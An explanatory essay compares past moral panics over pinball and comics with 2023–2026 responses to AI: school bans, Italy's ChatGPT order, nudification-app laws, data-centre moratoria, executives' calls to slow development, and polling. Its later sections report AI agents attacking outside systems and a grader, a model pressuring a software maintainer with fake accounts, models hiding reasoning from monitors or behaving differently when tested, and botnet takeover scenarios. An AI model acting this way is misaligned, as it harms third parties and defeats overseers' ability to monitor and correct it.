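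Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, worry more that researchers will get the answer wrong. They argue that persistent faults in research led to a misunderstanding of the harms of social media, and that scientists should correct these faults before many more studies of AI and children appear. Co-author Andrew Przybylski earlier ran the preregistered study of violent games and British teenagers.

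Better methods will not remove every disagreement. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) observe in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that surveys of social media often find worrying associations, while randomised trials find small, conflicting or no effects. Reviewers usually trust the trials and conclude that people worry too much. But a trial that gives a chatbot to individual students cannot show what happens when a whole class stops writing its own essays.

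A registry could reveal a new kind of failure early, which a four-week trial of healthy adults is unlikely to do. But like OpenAI's count of suicidal conversations, it could not show causation.

A lower standard of proof is dangerous. In 2025, a school that acted on the MIT preprint might have banned ChatGPT, while one that acted on Wang and Fan's paper might have given it to every pupil. Orben and Matias address this danger well by arguing that weak evidence should be enough to begin testing a remedy, but not to impose one permanently. A school could require pupils to write a first draft without AI in some classes and compare their unaided work at the end of term. Any such restriction would need an end date and a measurement that could show it wasn't working, both of which Marshfield's 32-year arcade ban lacked.

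## AI bans that were lifted and AI bans that have held

New York City's schools and Italy's data protection authority both blocked ChatGPT in early 2023. The schools dropped their block in May, after about four months, and the Italian authority lifted its order in April, after four weeks. New York's pinball ban had lasted 34 years. But the city's schools adopted a much wider AI ban in September 2026, and an EU ban on AI systems that make fake nude images of real people took effect that December. Nearly 500 American communities have also halted or banned new data centres. The pinball history is a fair guide to only some of these bans, depending mainly on who was said to be harmed.

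### New York City's schools

In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, New York City's education department blocked it on school networks and devices. Fox News quotes a spokesperson, Jenna Lyle, who cited harm to pupils' learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. She said the tool "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills", a claim nobody could yet have tested because the program was so new.

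New York City's block on ChatGPT in schools was milder than most people thought. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, schools chancellor David Banks (2023) explained that the education department had put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that any school could ask for access. He counted more than 1,000 news articles about the decision. In May he announced that schools would now encourage pupils and teachers to explore AI. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked its benefits, but that "initial caution was justified".

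The officials had changed their minds about how useful the tool was, but Banks did not say that anyone had found the original fear to be wrong. His main argument was that pupils would live and work in a world full of AI. He described a Queens middle school where pupils debated AI and prejudice and teachers tried using AI to plan lessons and grade papers, but he gave no measurements of learning. Pupils could also easily avoid the block by using a home computer or a phone with its own data connection, so the department lost little by dropping it, though Banks did not give this as a reason.

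Three years later a new mayor and chancellor changed course again. On 2 September 2026 they announced a one-year ban on generative AI for pupils up to the eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14 (ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, 2026). The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils. The new rules also forbid companion chatbots in every grade. Up to 50,000 high school pupils can take part in five AI trials, and all high school pupils get lessons on AI twice a year (Hetzscholdt, *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced*, 2026).

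The city again acted in a hurry. Days before term started, it had not said which tools the ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Hidalgo's *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (2026) credits organised parents with forcing the decision.

New York City's bans count against Grady and Castro's prediction that fear would decline as people got used to generative AI. New Yorkers had more than three years to get used to it, and their schools ended up with a stricter ban than the first. But one city is weak evidence of a trend, and the change of mayor may explain much of the difference.

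In *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, José Picardo (2026), who advises schools on technology, warns that the AI policies schools write now will outlive the alarm. Cohen and Garland both observed the same thing about earlier controls. New York's first block is a counterexample, and its second will expire after one school year unless the city renews it. A group of pupils, teachers, parents, officials and experts will assess the ban and recommend what to do next. This will be difficult because the ban applies to all the younger pupils at once and the trials involve only older ones, so the city cannot compare the younger pupils with similar children who kept using AI.

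The history of pinball gives some reason to expect this ban to loosen. Both bans depend on a claim about how a new device affects the children who use it, and officials imposed both before anyone had tested the claim on those children. But New York has better evidence about AI than LaGuardia had about pinball. In experiments, people who let AI do a task for them often did worse when they later worked without it, although most of these people were adults.

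### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The Garante had learned that some users' messages and payment details had been visible to other people, according to The Hill's *OpenAI*. It also questioned whether OpenAI had any legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, and worried that ChatGPT could produce false statements about real people.

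These complaints were about privacy law, and only a small part of them concerned children. The Garante did not argue that talking to ChatGPT would corrupt anybody. On 12 April it published the conditions for lifting the order, in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). By the end of the month OpenAI had to:

- show people a clear notice about how it used their data before they signed up;
- stop claiming that its contract with users entitled it to train on their data, and rely either on their consent or on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent but gives people a right to object;
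- let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and ask for false statements about them to be corrected or erased;
- ask users in Italy to confirm that they were adults.

The authority gave OpenAI until 30 September to introduce a proper age check that would exclude children under 13 and teenagers without a parent's consent. It also demanded a public information campaign across radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

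ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it had "addressed or clarified the issues". Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists changes including a form that let users anywhere in Europe keep their conversations out of training. These measures changed the service around the model more than the model itself, which could still invent facts about a person.

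The order therefore ended at least partly because the company changed its product. The Garante did not withdraw its concerns, and it continued its investigation. It had no trouble enforcing the order, which applied to only one company, and that company complied. The hardest question was whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for the data it had already used for training. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) pointed out that nobody had settled this, and suggested that regulators might fudge the issue for many AI systems.

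The Garante gave OpenAI a list of changes that would end the Italian ban, so the ban was always likely to be short. No official told pinball manufacturers what change would make their machines legal, and New York's ban continued for 29 years after the flipper was introduced.

### Fake nude images and the Grok scandal

A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked. These apps also go by names such as "undressers" and "clothes removers" (Euronews, 2026). The user needs only a photograph, which could come from a school website or a social media page.

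Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that about one in 17 said they had been the target of a fake nude image, and about one in eight said they knew somebody who had. The true share of victims may be higher, because people do not always find out that an image of them exists.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought the practice to far more people. Around the turn of 2026, users of Musk's social network, X, discovered that they could have Grok edit photographs of other people to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly, and some showed children. According to Techdirt, Musk joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini and replied "perfect" when he got it. As the press drew attention to the images of children, he warned that people who used Grok in this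 way would "suffer consequences".

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that January and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group included pictures of people in swimwear or underwear and could not tell which ones somebody had altered without consent, so the estimate is not a count of victims. Even if only one in a hundred showed a real person who had not agreed to it, that would be 30,000 images.

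Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. Victims are suing xAI, and xAI is suing some users who it says got around its safeguards.

### Why harm to someone else is different

Campaigners against pinball, comic books and video games thought these pastimes would change people for the worse. This claim is hard to test, and neither Wertham's case histories nor decades of research on violent games settled it.

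Showing that a fake nude image can hurt someone does not require a study of this kind. The person in the picture did not use the app or agree to the picture. A court can look at the image and the original photograph, ask whether she consented, and hear how people treated her after they saw it. Her complaint does not depend on whether the app also made its user crueller. Parents who disliked a video game could refuse to buy it, but she cannot protect herself by avoiding the app.

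American judges have treated the two kinds of harm differently even when applying the same legal test. California lost the violent games case in 2011 because it could not show harm to the children who played. In late 2020 Minnesota's highest court upheld a state law against sharing private sexual images without the subject's consent. In the decision, which Techdirt quotes at length, the judges cited the video game ruling and agreed that free speech protections covered such images. But they found the harm serious and the law narrow, since it applied only to people who shared an image intentionally and without consent, and had seven exemptions, including for journalism, medical treatment and scientific research.

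The difference is less clear when someone makes a fake image and never shows it to anyone. The subject may never learn about it, so the harm to her is harder to identify, although the picture could still leak. Lawmakers have to decide whether to punish people for sharing these images or to stop software from making them.

### Removing the images or banning the apps

Congress concentrated on sharing with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026 online platforms have also had to remove such an image, and any copies, within 48 hours of a request, according to the Federal Trade Commission in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month, Newsroom America reports. But the victim has to find the image first, and by then her classmates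 or colleagues may have seen it. The removal rule also does not restrict the app that made the image.

A Minnesota law aimed at apps took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids companies to let users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the legislature passed it almost unanimously. The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to use such a tool, even if the company did so unintentionally.

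xAI sued five days before the law took effect. Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, thinks nudification apps are harmful and that people should shun those who use them, but he agreed with xAI that the law was far too broad. It is not limited to images of children, which were already illegal, and it lacks the narrow limits that had saved Minnesota's earlier law. The US Justice Department also backed xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

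A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law in September, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. On 2 October, after the ban had lasted two months, an appeals court put it on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The dispute is about how the legislature wrote the law, and hardly anyone in the case denies that the images hurt people.

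The EU first relied on a law that governs online platforms, under which the European Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026. That law covered Grok only because Grok was part of X, as Tech Policy Press points out, and did not cover standalone nudification apps. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, helped fill this gap with an amendment to the EU's AI Act. The ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

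*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording of the AI Act ban. Nobody may sell or operate in the EU an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies to a developer if the system exists to make such material, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to do so without much technical work and the developer has no adequate safeguards. A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

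The second situation applies to a general chatbot like Grok. It also gives a developer a defence that Minnesota's law does not clearly offer, since a company with good safeguards is not in breach just because one determined user gets past them. Regulators and courts will still have to decide which safeguards are good enough.

The history of pinball gives little reason to expect that these bans will be repealed. Pinball's defenders could show that it was a game of skill, but nobody can show that a fake nude picture is harmless to the person in it. Familiarity should not make the problem disappear either, because the apps will have more victims as more people use them. Even Grady and Castro counted deepfakes among the legitimate concerns.

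Courts are more likely to narrow such laws, and they may do so with Minnesota's. Canada's law against crime comics failed in practice, and these bans could too, because an app's owner can easily operate from another country.

### Halts to data centre building

Data centres are buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Most of the local bans are moratoria, in which a council stops accepting applications for a fixed period while it writes new rules. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, lists the usual complaints: demand for electricity and water, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure. Residents often fear paying for that infrastructure through their electricity bills. According to a draft law in Memphis, a large centre may also need its own substations, battery storage and many backup generators, which take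 up land.

The number of these data center halts grew very quickly in 2026. By June, more than 300 bans and moratoria had been passed in the United States since 2023, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused data centers (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*). In California alone, local governments had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June (Ortiz, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*).

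Greenwood reports that voters chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November. Data centres were already a local issue in these communities, so the results do not measure national opinion.

States have been more cautious than towns. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found in June that state bills were struggling to pass. New York then became the first state to halt new hyperscale data centres, the enormous kind built by companies such as Google and Amazon. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that other governors were reluctant to copy it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) also lists temporary halts in San Francisco, in Hamilton, Ontario, and across Thailand.

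So far the halts have stopped little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. Many councils act before any company has applied to build. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes this as a new phase, in which officials use the time to prepare rules on land, water and power. Delayed projects are an incomplete measure of the halts' effect, because a developer may choose another town without applying.

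These complaints are mainly about the effects on neighbours, who live with the noise and may pay higher bills whether or not they use AI. Engineers can estimate most of the effects before construction by calculating how much power and water a site would need. That makes it easier to check whether the alarm is out of proportion to the harm than it was for comic books, although the answer will differ from place to place. A data centre that strains a small town's water supply may cause no trouble in a wetter region.

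Other fears about AI may still add to the opposition. Luccioni and LaCroix, who see much of the alarm about AI as a moral panic, accept that data centres have badly strained local power and water supplies. But they also describe protesters who carried pictures of killer robots alongside figures for chatbots' water use, and vandals who wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on an AI research institute in Montréal. Garland's phrase for this feature of a panic, "It's not just this", fits both groups.

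It is hard to say how many of the American moratoria have ended, because the published totals count places that have acted at some point, whether or not their moratoria are still in force. Some of the earlier ones have probably expired, but several councils have extended theirs. In November the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to continue its moratorium until 30 June 2027, and Memphis was working on permanent rules to follow its moratorium.

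Two older halts on new data centres outside the United States ended. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with a small scheme for energy-efficient ones. Amsterdam introduced a one-year halt in 2019, replaced it with limits on where and how much companies could build, and tightened its rules again in 2023. Both governments kept some restrictions because power or land was still short.

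New York needed revenue when it legalised pinball, and a town in the same position may decide to accept a data centre, especially if the developer offers to pay for its own power supply. But data centre moratoriums should end sooner than some pinball bans did. Oakland and Kokomo kept their pinball bans for decades because a ban with no end date stays in force until someone repeals it. A moratorium expires unless the council votes to extend it, so permanent building rules will probably replace most moratoriums within a few years.

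## Fear of losing control of AI, voiced by the people who build it

Since 2023, the heads of leading AI companies have warned that their technology might cause human extinction. In September 2026, leaders of the four biggest companies endorsed slower development because they feared that people could lose control of AI. Pinball manufacturers and comic book publishers, by contrast, had defended their products. Some critics think the AI companies are advertising their products' power, or seeking rules that would keep out competitors. Others think that the people who build AI know most about its dangers. The companies' behaviour in 2026 gives each side some support. They paused training and disclosed embarrassing failures, but Anthropic disclosed some incidents late and drafted a bill that would override state AI laws. In the incidents, AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks with little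 supervision) attacked outside systems without permission but did little damage.

### From one sentence to a call for legislation

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google. The executives risked little by signing, because the statement contained no demands on companies.

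Amodei has since said that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the danger. According to Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, he was still warning against "doomerism" in a January 2026 essay, by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he also named AI companies as a danger in the essay, since they control large data centres and can influence many millions of users.

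The alarm grew that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development. An Anthropic employee resigned over safety in early September, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

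A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had started to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

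He proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in evaluators, the only one of these steps it could take alone.

Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay's general direction within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. President Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

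On 30 November the companies made more specific proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for a federal law. The law would require risk assessments and audits, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), the government could also block training or a release. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

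In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) could exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even an AI with the right aims if they could not understand it. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

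Researchers raised the alarm as well as company heads. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he reasoned that AI systems are learning to game the grading because training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

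On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and, according to Claims Journal, cites the company leaders' own warnings about AI. Mesquite, by contrast, had defended its arcade age limit with little more than a few truancy arrests.

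### The "inverted panic"

In Cohen's model, moral entrepreneurs denounce somebody else. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI panic reverses this pattern, because chief executives, chief scientists and major investors lead the alarm about products they sell. Its folk devil is an imaginary machine with a will of its own.

Luccioni and LaCroix think the companies gain from voicing this fear. A product that could end civilisation must be extremely powerful, so the warning advertises it and helps to justify more investment, supposedly in safer systems. The warning also draws attention away from present disputes over water, electricity, working conditions and the use of other people's writing and art. When something goes wrong, a company can blame the "autonomy" of its software. They give the example of the Hugging Face attack, where they argue that talk of rogue agents made OpenAI's security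 failures look like unpredictable software quirks rather than a matter for ordinary cybersecurity and product safety rules.

They are right that OpenAI was responsible for the agents it built and ran. But the two accounts of the attack are compatible, because a company can be careless with software that also does things nobody asked for. Knowing that agents are unpredictable makes it more careless to run them without strong safeguards.

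The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is harder to support. American communities halted data centres in record numbers in the year when executives' warnings were loudest, and legislators wrote dozens of bills about chatbots and children. Attention to present harms might have grown even faster without such talk, but it did not disappear.

A similar dispute took place a year earlier. Fortune (2025) quoted the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who described the campaign about extinction as top-down rather than grassroots. The writer Matthew Adelstein replied that the risks most people feared were cheating, bias and job losses, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If he is right, the executives cannot have created most of the public's worry about AI, though they may have added to it.

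The advertising theory also does not easily explain the employee who resigned, or Hinton, who had left Google before he signed the 2023 statement. It best explains general remarks about how powerful future AI will be, which require no sacrifice from an executive and may impress investors.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes its own rules to suit itself. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot.

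In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks accused companies of wanting a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, an evaluation group that Amodei had named as a possible watchdog.

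Sacks has called the alarm "almost like a moral panic" and said there was "very little evidence" of imminent catastrophe. Yet in the same interview, reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". He therefore accepts that some of the danger is real, and he disagrees with Amodei mostly about how great it is and who should control it.

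Other critics focus on how executives talk. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026) called for prudence rather than fear in regulating AI. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Curi writes that AI leaders are turning a complicated debate into "an impossible moral panic" by constantly warning of catastrophe. This is a fair complaint about the politics, but warnings that don't help legislators can still be true.

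The history of pinball and comics gives some reason to suspect the motives of companies that call for action against their own industry. Gottlieb blamed the bingo machines promoted by its rival Bally, and the Comics Code hurt William Gaines's horror titles far more than Archie. But those companies wanted action against their competitors' products, whereas Amodei and Altman want limits that would apply to their own most advanced models.

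A leading company still has an obvious interest in limits of that kind, because they can keep its rivals behind it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. Karpf agreed with Amodei that competition was making the danger worse, but did not trust the industry to police itself.

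Whether the rules would also hurt small companies depends on how legislators write them. Amodei has praised state laws that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, notes that startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. He recommends listening to Amodei with "healthy skepticism", since Anthropic's rapidly rising value gives him a large stake in the outcome.

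### Did the companies accept any cost?

Executives' statements cannot show which of these explanations is right, because sincere and cynical people could say the same things. Actions that cost money are better evidence. Sacks proposed such a test in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. He wrote, in a post quoted by Berkowitz, that if they refused, their appeal would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture".

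OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down to some extent. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September, the second such halt in three months. The company said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in safety tests. Altman also put off selling shares to the public, saying OpenAI had too much safety work to do. Anthropic postponed some releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks.

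A company that was only advertising would have little reason to accept these delays. But both of OpenAI's halts came soon after it disclosed misconduct by its agents, so it may have wanted to repair its reputation or avoid a stricter law. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Six weeks is also a short delay, and Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale that autumn.

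Under Sacks's test, slowing down at a real sacrifice is some evidence of sincerity, but carrying on would not have proved that the companies were insincere. A company that sincerely fears AI may expect a less careful competitor to overtake it if it stops alone. Amodei uses this argument to support a law that binds everyone, and to support keeping any slowdown among democracies shorter than their lead over China. But a company that wanted to burden its rivals could make the same argument.

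### Support for binding law

If Amodei is sincere, he should support a law that restrains Anthropic even when that is inconvenient. His November proposal would do this by letting the government stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. The proposal is hard to see as mere advertising, since a general promise to behave responsibly would have restricted Anthropic less.

The best evidence for capture is a bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Curi reports that the bill would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and defined an AI catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths. After criticism, a senior Anthropic official backed away from parts of it. The company says it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes rigorous federal rules. State laws had already defined catastrophes by number of deaths, so that part of the bill was less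 unusual than its critics suggested.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist, made a similar accusation against OpenAI, saying that its policy proposals were vague and that it ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI replied that it had worked with both parties and with state governments across the country.

A single federal law could give the government real power over the largest AI developers while freeing them from dozens of different state rules. A company's support for such a law would not show which part it wanted more. Its lobbying would be better evidence if Congress kept the restraints and dropped the protection from state laws. By early December, Congress had passed nothing that could provide this test.

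### What insiders disclosed, and when

A company that used danger to advertise its AI would publicise failures that made the AI look formidable. Only some of the disclosures fit this description. OpenAI reported that agents searching federal websites had found unsecured access keys and had reposted public information where nobody had asked them to. These mistakes were embarrassing and did little to make the AI look formidable, and they gave politicians and opposing lawyers material to use against the company.

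Anthropic's timing was worse. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. A company needs time to establish what happened, but the delay weakens the claim that outsiders can rely on AI developers for prompt warnings.

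Employees give a less polished account than their executives. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These people were speaking against their employers' interests, and some were contradicting their employers, so a coordinated marketing campaign is an unlikely explanation for what they said.

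They are not a random sample of experts, though. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for responsible practices. These recruits were probably more worried about AI than other specialists before they saw the company's secret models. Two dozen sources also cannot show what proportion of the staff agrees with them.

The record fits a mixture of real fear and commercial interest among AI developers better than advertising alone. But sincere people can still be wrong. Wertham seems to have believed that comics were damaging children, yet he altered his evidence. A financial motive doesn't make a warning false either, so the evidence about AI agents has to be judged on its merits.

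### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Descriptions of the Hugging Face attack differ widely. In Amodei's account, a "fanatically devoted collective" of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group tried to hack the system that graded its work. Luccioni and LaCroix call it a hacking incident and blame OpenAI's security failures, though in a footnote they say only that the agents "accessed the Internet in order to examine datasets" on the site. Amodei's wording suggests motives the agents may not have had, while the footnote makes the attack sound like ordinary research. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

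The incidents on government websites were milder. At the Department of Education, OpenAI's agents found developers' keys for retrieving government data but gathered only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, they took freely available information and posted it elsewhere. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it. Neither agency found that the agents had obtained confidential information or damaged its systems.

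In a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks, so the test did not represent ordinary use. When the institute repeated the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. Statements that they were being tested also appeared more often in their output, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside a test.

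In these incidents, agents from more than one company took harmful or unauthorised actions on real systems while carrying out tasks that people had given them. That is much better evidence than LaGuardia had for his claim that pinball led children into crime. The agents did not need hatred or a wish for power to act this way. A system trained to get a high score may attack the grader because that raises the score, which is the problem Christiano described.

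### From small incidents to catastrophe

For incidents like these to lead to a disaster, agents would have to become much more capable, keep their tendency to exceed instructions, get past stronger safeguards and then resist attempts to shut them down. In his warning about the internet, Amodei explicitly assumes a group of agents with greater abilities and about the same faults. Abilities have been growing quickly, but the faults could shrink as researchers study them. None of the 2026 incidents shows agents surviving a determined effort to stop them.

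The faults could also become harder to see. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave a misleading account of it. One argued that models smarter than their developers would be able to trick them. Good behaviour in tests would then be weaker evidence of safety just as the models became more dangerous. Outsiders cannot check most of these reports because the models are secret. This is a good reason to have independent evaluators inside the companies, whether the reports are accurate or exaggerated.

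Cohen's usual test for disproportion, comparing the alarm with a count of the harm, does not work for human extinction caused by AI. The fact that it has not happened is weak evidence about systems that do not yet exist. Calling the alarm a panic therefore assumes that the risk is small, just as Christiano's forecast assumes that current methods of control will fail. Small failures can still help researchers estimate the risk, as near misses help aviation investigators, if companies report them fully.

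By September 2027, when Amodei's window of 6 to 12 months ends, evaluators may be able to check part of his warning by judging whether agents could take over large parts of the internet. He predicted that agents would have this ability, so the absence of an attack by then would not refute him.

Sacks disagrees with Luccioni and LaCroix about almost everything else, but all three want ordinary law to hold AI companies responsible for what their products do. The European Union is moving in this direction and will apply strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. Liability law is well suited to incidents like those of 2026, in which investigators can identify the company and the damage is small enough to pay for. It is much less useful against the disaster Amodei fears, because courts award compensation after the harm, and no company could pay for the loss of the internet.

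## Whether alarm about AI has faded: the polling record since 2021

Americans became much more concerned about AI between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, and their concern has stayed at about the same level since. In May 2023 Grady and Castro predicted that fear of generative AI would soon peak and then decline as people got used to it. Concern stopped rising roughly when they expected, but it had not declined by 2026, even though about half of American adults now use chatbots. While the national figure has held steady, people aged 50 to 64 have become less worried and people under 30 much more worried. Young adults are now the Americans most likely to expect AI to be bad for society, whereas in the earlier media panics adults worried about what children enjoyed.

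### Testing the 2023 forecast

Once a year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentages for all adults and for each age group, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

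| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 18 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 15 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 11 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 9 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

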